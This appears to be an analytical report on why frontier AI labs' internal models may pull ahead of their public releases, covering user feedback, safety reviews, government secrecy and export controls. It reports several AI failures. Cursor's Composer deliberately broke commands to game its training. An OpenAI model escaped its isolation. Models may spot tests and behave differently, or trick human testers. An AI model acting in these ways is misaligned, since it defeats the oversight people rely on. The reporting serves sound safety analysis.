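Labs could still end up with similar delays without agreeing on dates. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a joint safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If its standards added a month of work before every release, both K and L would rise by a month and no member would fall behind another. Outside evaluators with employee-like access, whom Amodei wants at every lab, could check that members were following the standards and see how long a finished model had gone unreleased, which competitors and customers currently have to guess.

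## What labs learn and gain from releasing models

A lab that keeps a model internal gives up more than sales income. Customers find faults and uses that staff would miss, their feedback can become training data, and a well-known model may help the lab hire. But these benefits are a reason to release the best model quickly only if the lab can't get them another way, such as by selling a weaker model or having its own staff and agents use the best one.

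### Feedback from users

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became more reliable mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. He sees no reason why very advanced AI should be different.

A lab's own staff can do some of this work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, improved its monitoring and then restored limited access. It says the experience reinforced the value of releasing models in steps. But OpenAI learned all this from internal use, so the case is also evidence that a lab can find serious faults before it releases a model to customers.

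Users' choices can also train a model directly. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company retrained Tab in 2025 using the suggestions people accepted and rejected.

In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected score for making a suggestion is

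0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real scoring rule also accounts for the size of the edit and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

This kind of training needs users' reactions to the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor had to release the new version to users and collect fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so there was plenty of data to collect.

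The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected at least 21% fewer. Most of the improvement came from leaving out unwanted suggestions, and it is hard to learn which ones those are without watching people work.

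The measured gains were smaller when Cursor tried a similar method on Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Composer also found ways to cheat. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued a broken command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task.

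The method needs reactions to the model being trained, so a lab that sells only a distilled model can't use the method directly on its best model. Customers' reactions to the distilled model would still show what people want, but not which mistakes the larger model makes.

It is less clear how much the largest labs depend on such data. Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label answers, and released a new model only every few months.

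Labs' terms also limit which user data they can train on. In late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could train on consumers' chats unless they opted out, but by default didn't train on what businesses sent through their paid services. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, so if its terms are still similar, it can't train on most of the work its customers pay for, though it can learn from their complaints and bug reports.

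### Outside expertise

Labs know little about most fields besides AI. One frontier lab researcher told Field and colleagues that this gives labs "vast incentives" to trade with people who know more. Suppose a drug company could make $10 million from a month's use of a model, while the lab could make only $1 million by trying to develop drugs itself. Both gain if the drug company pays the lab any amount between those two figures for that month's use.

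This argument doesn't necessarily require a public release. The lab could give the drug company restricted access, as Anthropic did with the organisations that first used Mythos Preview. Field and colleagues group arguments like this one with suggestions that labs could sell distilled or limited versions and keep the most advanced systems internal.

With a public release, a lab doesn't have to know in advance who will find a valuable use for the model. If it restricts access, it can easily identify the large drug companies, but it is much less likely to pick a small firm or hospital department with an unusual problem that the model happens to solve.

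### The case for gradual release

OpenAI also argues, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, that releasing models in steps makes AI safer. If AI arrived in one sudden leap, it says, a lab could only practise for that moment and treat its current systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI says it took this approach when it first held back GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this policy iterative deployment, and also wants it to give society time to adapt.

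Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the post subtly tipped OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Releasing models in small steps is careful if a lab learns from each step before taking the next, but the same policy can justify haste if critics have to prove harm first.

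Faster research also makes it harder to keep the improvement between releases small. If a lab releases a model every two and a half months and research speeds up tenfold, each release contains about 25 months of progress at the old pace. To keep each improvement as small as before, the lab would have to release a model about once a week.

Releasing models gives society time to adapt, but the lab itself gets little of that benefit. A company that cared only about its own position would have no strong reason to give up a research advantage to provide it.

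### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, helped found Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. In a Bloomberg interview quoted by GZERO Media, he said the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it "will not do anything else up until then". *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that the founders promised to avoid the distraction of "product cycles" and short-term commercial pressure.

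In another early interview, published by WHBL, Sutskever said that SSI's work would eventually change everything we know about AI, and that the most important safety work would take place then. If he is right, a lab may learn little about the safety of superintelligence from selling today's models. OpenAI's argument, by contrast, depends on each system being similar enough to the next for lessons to carry over.

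Sutskever also argued that a lab without products can devote a larger share of its resources to research. When he spoke to Patel in November 2025, SSI had raised $3 billion. He said this gave SSI more for research than the comparison with larger labs suggested, because those labs use much of their computing power to serve customers, hire engineers and salespeople, and assign researchers to product features. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone.

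By then, Sutskever was less sure that SSI should release nothing. When Patel asked whether it still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He still liked the idea of staying out of what he called the rat race. But he said the plan might change if superintelligence took a long time, or so that the world could see powerful AI, which he considered valuable. He thought reading an essay about what AI will do was nothing like seeing an AI do it. He now put more weight on releasing AI in steps and in advance, and said even a lab that went straight to superintelligence would release it gradually.

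SSI hasn't visibly changed course since. When NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in July, the joint press release still called SSI a "straight-shot" lab with one product. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, and that one of them expected a launch within days. As of 14 November, SSI had still released no model, product, paper or public demonstration, according to FutureSearch (2026). FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) gives a 42% chance that SSI will still have shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

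Investors have put about $8 billion into SSI, which has no users. Outsiders can't yet tell whether it can keep up with labs that have customers, because they have no SSI model to test. Anthropic couldn't easily operate without customers, since it needs sales to pay for the computing power it has ordered.

### Recruiting and reputation

Researchers can judge a lab by the models it sells, so a good release may help it hire. Field and colleagues mention a "culture of boasting about capabilities" among the pressures to release models. But a lab can also boast about a model it keeps internal, as OpenAI did with its olympiad result and Anthropic with Mythos Preview's test scores.

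Unreleased models may attract researchers too. One former frontier lab researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs expect fast progress largely because they have seen it firsthand. Others said that strong believers in AI often leave universities to join the labs. Neither remark shows that people change jobs to use better models, but ambitious researchers would presumably prefer to work with the most advanced ones.

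SSI has hired about 50 people without releasing anything. Sutskever's reputation from earlier work probably helped, so a less famous founder might find hiring this way harder. SSI lost a founder, Daniel Gross, to Meta in 2025, but Sutskever attributes this to money. He says Meta tried to buy SSI, that leaving gave Gross a lot of cash he could use soon, and that nobody else from SSI joined Meta.

A lab can also show its work privately to the people it most wants to impress. NVIDIA invested in SSI after getting what the two companies called "rare access" to its research. A lab could give similar access to a senior researcher it hoped to hire. Reputation therefore looks like a weak reason to release a model quickly. It may become weaker if labs need fewer researchers, which a professor interviewed by Field and colleagues expected to happen once AI could improve itself.

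### What research automation changes

Automating research gives a lab thousands of new internal users. Agents that write code and run experiments all day will find many of the faults that outside programmers would have found. Much of this work also produces its own feedback, because a program either runs or crashes, and an experiment either beats the previous result or doesn't. One frontier lab researcher told Field and colleagues that once models could evaluate their own answers well enough, human time would no longer be a major constraint on progress.

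Even in coding, though, the agents can't fully replace customers. Jackson and colleagues found it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. An agent can check whether code works but has more trouble predicting whether a person will find the change useful or irritating.

The problem is greater in medicine, law and everyday use, where most answers have no automatic test. A lab can pay doctors and lawyers to judge its models' answers, but it would struggle to match the volume of feedback from a popular product. For example, a reviewer who judged one code suggestion every five seconds would get through 5,760 in an eight-hour day. Reviewing 1% of Tab's daily requests would take about 700 reviewers, and they wouldn't know what each programmer had been trying to do.

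In five of the interviews in Field and colleagues' study, participants named data as a possible limit on AI that does AI research. One said data limits how far self-improvement can go. If that is right, faster research could make outside feedback more valuable, because the lab would sooner run out of other things to learn from. But a lab could get much of that feedback from a public model that blocks help with AI research, as Fable does in part.

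Faster research also makes feedback go out of date sooner. Suppose a lab releases a model two months after staff get it, and users need another two months to reveal its worst faults. If research is ten times faster, the lab's internal models will have improved by then as much as they would have in 40 months at the old pace, and the faults might no longer matter. The lab could release its models sooner to get the feedback in time, or rely more on its own agents and stop waiting for customers.

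Sutskever's idea of superintelligence would give labs a much stronger reason to release their models. He compares it to a very bright 15-year-old who doesn't know much and has to learn each job by doing it. Patel adds that if copies of one model worked throughout the economy and pooled what they learned, the model could become superintelligent in practice without automating AI research. A lab that kept such a model internal would stop it from learning most jobs, so the lab's best model for nursing, for example, would probably be the one nurses were already using.

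## Delays caused by safety testing

A lab that wants to sell its best model has to test it, fix any problems and decide whether it is safe enough to release. This can take weeks or months, and the lab's staff can often use the model for research in the meantime. The gap between internal and public models can therefore widen even if nobody at the lab wants to withhold models from the public.

### Why stronger models take longer to test

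OpenAI's rules required more safety work on GPT-6 Astra than on any earlier model. On 7 August 2026, the company concluded that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in those rules. It confirmed this on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

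According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company in the meantime stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, put its largest planned training run on hold and began moving research jobs into more secure systems. OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But it released Astra about a month after first suspecting that the model was Critical, so a demanding review doesn't have to take half a year.

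Models that work alone for days or weeks can take steps that each look harmless but together lead to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore wants its tests to run for about as long as the real work does. A lab can run a thousand week-long tests at once, but it still waits about a week for the results, and another week if it changes the model and retests it. OpenAI announced a mathematical result from one such model in about May 2026, but two months later, after a pause for fixes, even its own staff had only limited access to the model.

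If research speeds up and testing doesn't, the lab makes more progress during each review. At double speed, an eight-week review leaves public models behind internal ones by what used to be 16 weeks of progress.

A lab can also finish models faster than it can review them. Suppose a lab finishes a new model every ten weeks and takes eight weeks to review it. Research then doubles in speed, so the lab finishes a model every five weeks, but its testers can still review only one at a time. If they always pick the newest model, they skip three out of every eight, and the models they approve are eight to twelve weeks old at release, up from eight before. The lab could avoid this by hiring enough testers to review two models at once.

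### What Axios reported in November 2026

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story published on 24 November, reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. In internal tests, the models have reportedly been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control.

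Some staff think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People inside and outside the companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. One idea is to offer outsiders only products for business, science or mathematics that draw on those models. This would resemble selling finished work, and it would make the gap permanent for safety reasons even if no lab cared about its research advantage.

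OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. It gave the example of the recent model whose pretraining it had delayed to improve security.

With that many sources, the debate is almost certainly real. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the story doesn't include test scores, model names or the dates when staff got the models. "Far more powerful" could mean one ordinary generation ahead or several. Brinton compared Anthropic's internal and public models and found an average gap of only about two months of progress, but the comparison ended in September, and Mills reports that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at both companies. Neither company disputed in its published reply that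 it has much stronger models than the public does.

Mills also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If so, the proof is better evidence of a gap than it seemed from press reports that named no version. But a research version had also made the failed attempt that Anthropic described in August, so it would help if the company confirmed which model produced the proof.

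Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. They would have less reason to fear this if they expected their company to keep its best models internal, so the pressure to release is evidently still strong.

### OpenAI's review stages

OpenAI published its new requirements in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next one.

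| Stage | Where the model works | What OpenAI requires | Who has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems with no internet access | Isolation and constant monitoring | Researchers, if a safety problem stops the work |
| Staff use | Ordinary company systems, including Slack, source code and the internet | A review, tests of the model's behaviour and of how easily people can monitor it, and filters against misuse | Staff and the public |
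| Public release | Customers' systems | A second review, more safety tests, and outside testing for the most capable models | The public only |

A safety review before public release adds directly to the lag between internal and public access. A review before internal use delays both staff and the public, so it doesn't add to that lag if the model does no serious work until staff get it.

But a model can do serious work in the research stage. OpenAI gives the example of a group of 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It cites this as a reason for strict controls on research, where it sometimes runs models on a larger scale than customers do. The release lag for such a model starts before either review, and both reviews lengthen it. Counting from the day the model appears in employees' version of ChatGPT would understate the lag.

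The rules may also shorten the last part of the wait before release, because OpenAI sets up the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons for staff as for the public, which leaves it less to build. But 日本時事新聞 reports that before OpenAI releases its most capable models, it reviews the warnings its monitors raised during staff use. If it rushed the period of staff use, it would have fewer warnings to learn from. It also has to allow time for outside testers.

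How much the reviews delay releases will depend on how often OpenAI fails a model. The company says it will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. A committee of its nonprofit's board oversees these decisions. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign site, quotes him as saying that it had asked for more information many other times.

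OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after one of them got around its isolation. Like Anthropic's delay to pretraining, the pause needn't have widened the gap, because staff had to wait too. It also makes OpenAI's safety concerns more believable, because a lab that only wanted an excuse to keep a model for research would have no reason to stop the research.

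### When rules cover release but not internal use

Anthropic points out that an internal model isn't automatically safe, which is a serious objection to internal-only use as a safety measure. Keeping a model internal reduces the risk of misuse, because employees are easier to trust than anonymous customers, but it does much less to reduce the risk that the model itself behaves badly. Kwon and Casper note that internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access, and that staff may be able to change a model's instructions. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents.

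Outsiders also have less chance to find the faults. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that.

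A rule that requires tests only before release does not address these risks, and it gives the lab a reason to keep its models internal. A lab might finish a model on 1 January and need four months to test it fully.

| When the lab has to test | Staff get the model | The public gets it | Time only staff have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All before release | 1 January | 1 May | 4 months |
| Half before staff use, half before release | 1 March | 1 May | 2 months |
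| All before staff use | 1 May | 1 May | None |
| Before release, but the lab never releases it | 1 January | Never | No limit |

The public waits equally long in the first three cases, but the lab gets a four-month head start in the first and none in the third. If testing took twice as long, the lab in the first case could continue its research while customers waited until September. The lab in the third case would have to wait too, so it would have a strong reason to speed up testing.

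Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview was close to the first case. Staff could use the model after a 24-hour review, and the public then waited 15 weeks. OpenAI's older rules depended on a model's abilities. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" abilities needed adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" abilities also needed them during development, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level.

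Lawmakers can create the same incentive. Kwon and Casper find that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, could be enforced only after a company released a system.

Rules that cover internal use as well as public release slow the lab's own progress, so they delay both internal and public models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, so with a fixed amount of computing power those models can do about a sixth less work.

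Such rules don't force a lab to release anything, and a lab that is the only one to adopt them risks falling behind its competitors. OpenAI has therefore proposed that labs agree on a series of capability thresholds and prove that their safeguards work before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company hasn't specified the first threshold or how a lab would pass it.

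### Whether automated testing could shorten reviews

AI can already do some of the testing. OpenAI has a method called Deployment Simulation, which puts a new model into past conversations to predict how often it will misbehave after release. AI Brief (2026) reports that OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and that the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the method predicted 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, the true figure might be about 7 or 15. OpenAI also tried the method on 120,000 records of coding agents working inside the company, simulating the agents' tools so that they couldn't affect live systems.

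That is accurate enough to catch common faults before customers do, but rare ones are harder to catch. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 12% chance of appearing in 1.3 million, but a product that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce it about ten times a day. Old conversations also can't include tasks that people will think of only once they have a better model.

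OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes several other kinds of test and the shortcomings of each. These include fixed sets of questions, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. One difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently, and running more tests of the same kind won't solve this.

OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Testing could then speed up along with research, provided the lab can trust the models doing the testing. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. People would then need an independent way to check the AI testers' conclusions, which would also take time.

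Suppose people spend one week of an eight-week review weighing the evidence and deciding. If research went ten times as fast, the review would have to take under six days to keep the gap from growing. The lab would miss that target even if AI did everything else instantly.

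## Government pressure for secrecy and for access

A government can prevent a lab from releasing a model even after the lab has finished its own safety tests. The US government did so in June 2026. Officials have reasons to want the best models kept secret, but they also want government agencies to use them and American companies to sell them.

### Why a government might want secrecy

An intelligence agency can use a model that finds unknown software flaws to break into a rival's computers. Each flaw is useful only until somebody fixes it, so the agency loses its advantage if everyone gets the model and can find the same flaws.

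Releases also help foreign rivals catch up. Labs worry that they might lose customers to them, and governments worry that a rival country's military will benefit too.

Theft is the most extreme case because a thief who copies a model's weights gets all its abilities at once. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that his worst fear was China stealing an automated AI researcher just as research began to accelerate rapidly. China could then automate its own research immediately, even if it had been far behind.

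In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe how such a theft might work. Chinese spies use an insider's login to get into about 25 servers that run Agent-2, and they copy about 4% of the model from each. Each piece takes a couple of minutes to leave the data centre, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours.

The risk of theft is a better argument for security than for withholding a model. Customers send questions to a lab's servers and get answers, so they never receive the weights. Selling a model puts copies on more machines, which gives a thief more places to try, but in AI 2027 the spies steal a model that OpenBrain has never released.

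Secrecy can also harm national security. Banks, hospitals and power companies need strong models to find security flaws in their own systems before attackers do. One researcher told Field and colleagues that internal-only deployment was "a big risk factor" because outsiders would have less information. If a rival makes the same discovery independently, secrecy will only have stopped the country's own people from preparing for it.

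### How two forecasts expect secrecy to grow

In Aschenbrenner's forecast, labs at first protect their secrets about as well as an ordinary start-up does. As AI improves, he expects officials to take notice and labs to adopt isolated data centres and strict vetting. He expects that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will be running some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental work as well as people. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the labs would work with the government much as defence contractors do. He suggests that close allies such as Britain could join, and that America could offer other countries peaceful uses of the technology.

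In AI 2027, the company OpenBrain chooses secrecy and the government goes along with it. OpenBrain has already decided not to release Agent-2 when it shows the model to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute in February 2027. It shows them the model because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop the company. The officials care most about hacking, and AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, but the president's advisers, who are technology executives, talk him out of it.

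After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team. Later in the story, America's allies know much less than American officials. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the British never see the internal models.

By December 2026, there was no public sign of a single government project like the one Aschenbrenner predicted. The labs were still competing, and two of them had released new flagship models the month before. But intelligence officials had gained a larger role. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the administration's AI task force, called the Super Intelligence Force.

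US allies have also had to wait for access to new models, as they do in the AI 2027 scenario. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the White House asked the two labs to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US systems were secure. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation for the request: "Because they're American companies".

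### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

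This is the clearest known case of internal models giving labs and a government important knowledge that the public lacked. It is weaker evidence about the release lag, because "recent months" could mean two months or six, and outsiders don't know when staff began using the models.

The statement also doesn't show that the government wanted the models themselves kept internal. The companies say they test for this ability before release partly to give defenders time to act. They are also strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If those safeguards worked, a lab could sell such a model and still keep the methods secret.

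Anthropic treated another discovery from the same week differently. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the company announced on the Monday that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. Anthropic has published its papers on lattice cryptography, the kind of mathematics behind several of those standards, and says they are unrelated to the weaknesses it is keeping secret. So a company can publish whichever of an unreleased model's results seem harmless and withhold the rest.

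Secrecy about methods and secrecy about models are separate choices. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 while redacting much of METR's evidence about how the company does research. In April, it published detailed test results for Mythos Preview, but almost nobody outside the company could use the model. A lab directly widens the gap between internal and public capabilities only when it keeps a model from the public. Keeping methods secret mainly protects its lead over rivals.

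A dangerous discovery can still delay a release if the lab doesn't trust its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will probably take longer. If a lab waited for all of them to switch before releasing a model that could repeat the discovery, it could wait for years.

Secrecy may not protect the discovery for long. Two labs independently found weaknesses within months of each other, so a third could too. The companies point out that American labs aren't the only ones doing research. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

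### Government testing before release

American labs don't have to let the government test a model before they release it, but an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 encourages them to. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order states that it does not require a licence or approval before release.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, in consultation with other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". According to another law firm, Pillsbury, a developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. This review could add a month to the lag if the developer has already finished its own tests, but it needn't delay the release if the developer runs them during those 30 days.

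The wait could also be longer, because the order sets no deadline for officials to respond. Wilson Sonsini (2026), also a law firm, adds that the assessments are classified and that officials will share the results with developers only "as appropriate". A lab could therefore wait for an assessment and learn little about how to fix its model.

Outsiders know even less. So far, the government has disclosed less about its tests than the labs have about most of the models they sell. Officials finished the detailed testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that they still hadn't published it. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but the administration then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's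 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The Commerce Department has a testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. This arrangement might make it easier for the White House to influence the testers if it wanted a model held back or released quickly.

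### Delays the government has asked for or ordered

The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their release, even though US officials had helped test Fable's safeguards in the preceding weeks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of testing by the company, the US government, Britain's institute and private organisations. Voluntary testing therefore didn't protect Anthropic from having to withdraw the models.

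The two sides disagree about why it happened, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, by then a former White House official, said that a trusted partner had shown a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon. He said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases.

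For 18 days, the order widened the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models. It barred foreign customers and the company's foreign employees from access, but not its American staff. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies were the first outsiders to get Mythos 5 back, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Ordinary customers got Fable 5 back a few days later.

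The government also asked OpenAI to delay a model's release. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) reports that Sam Altman told staff in June about a request to offer GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners, with officials approving access "customer by customer." According to Stan, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI complied. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the resulting rules as ad hoc.

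Both delays seem to have been fairly short. SemiAnalysis was comparing GPT-5.6 with Fable 5 by late August, so the preview probably ended within two months. Officials cited security in both cases, and nothing published suggests that they wanted to reserve either model for AI research.

### Legal powers over release

The government could use several laws to delay a model or keep its methods secret. It has used export controls to restrict access to models that were already on sale.

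| Power | What it could do | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence before foreigners get a model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Restrict dealings with foreigners in an emergency | None to delay a model |
| Defense Production Act | Make companies give government orders priority, or report information | President Biden used it to require safety reports, but not to delay a model |
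| Invention Secrecy Act | Keep a patent application secret | None known for a leading lab's model |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Discourage or bar military purchases from a company | Anthropic, 2026, in a dispute over military uses |

The government imposed the export controls through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, and officials don't have to consult the public first. According to Rozenshtein, the government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

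The letter may have gone beyond the law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, including China and Russia, but covered all foreign nationals. Export rules also apply when a company "releases" technology to a foreigner. A customer who types a question into Fable never sees its weights or code, so it is doubtful that answering counts as a release. The government could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities by distilling it. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

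The emergency powers act might not cover a model's answers, because it exempts "informational materials". The Invention Secrecy Act applies only to patent applications, so it doesn't cover a new training method that a lab keeps as a trade secret.

Export controls are also poorly suited to keeping a model from Americans. The June order had that effect only because Anthropic couldn't reliably check its customers' nationality. If a lab could check, the same order would let American customers use the newest model and limit only foreign customers to an older one.

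Anthropic accepts the government having the power to stop an unsafe release, but wants Congress to create a transparent process based on technical facts. Amodei had called for such a power, and for protection against political favouritism, days before the letter arrived. A clear law might make delays more frequent, but labs would know what they had to do to end one.

A government request can be hard to refuse even when no law backs it. Bove noted that a public fight with the administration could have threatened Anthropic's plans to list its shares. When the controls ended, the company promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release.

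### Pressure for wider access

The government also has strong reasons to want models released. Rozenshtein thought officials wanted to settle the dispute over Fable quickly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Tech Policy Press describes a growing conflict between controlling access to advanced models and encouraging companies to spread them. If American labs sold only old models, foreign customers would have more reason to choose Chinese ones, whose public versions trail by about seven months on average.

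Government agencies also want to use the models themselves. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But an agency can get the newest model without the public getting it, so government pressure for access doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between internal and public models.

Officials have also asked to know more about what happens inside the labs. On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to set minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. But the auditors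 have no deadline for finishing their work, and hiring one doesn't oblige a lab to release anything.

Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought the government might stop a lab from keeping its best models to itself. One said "the FBI would raid them", while others expected slower measures such as transparency requirements.

In 2026 the government acted against Anthropic within days of a release, so intervention is plausible. But all of its known requests and orders for delay reduced access to a model, and none of the powers in the table clearly lets it make a lab sell a model to the public. If officials stopped a lab from keeping its best model to itself, they might take access only for themselves and their contractors, leaving everyone else with the older model.

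## Signs that would show the gap growing

To outsiders, a growing gap can look exactly like faster progress, because in both cases labs release better models and announce more impressive results. Telling the two apart requires some information about unreleased models. The table ranks seven possible signs by how well they distinguish the two, starting with the best.

| Measure | What a growing gap would look like | What else could cause it | Who can see it |
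|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score difference between the best internal and best public model on the same tests | The difference widens and stays wide over several releases | Tests that happen to suit one model, or more computing power for the internal one | The lab, and any evaluators it lets in |
| 2. Release lag | The lag gets longer, or shortens by less than research speeds up | A count that starts earlier in a model's life | The lab, and outsiders if it publishes the dates |
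| 3. Sales of restricted or weaker versions | The public version falls further below the best one, or waits longer to catch up | A wider range of cheap models, with the best one still on sale | Anyone can see what is on sale, but few can test the restricted model |
| 4. Results credited to unreleased models | Public models take longer to match each result | More experts or computing power behind the result, or a greater wish for publicity | Anyone, if the lab announces the result |
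| 5. Research speed-up | It rises by a larger factor than the lag falls | Faster progress at every lab, with releases keeping up | The lab, and any evaluators it lets in |
| 6. Share of computing power spent on internal use | The share rises, especially for running unreleased models | Larger experiments, or cheaper ways to serve customers | The lab, and investors in part |
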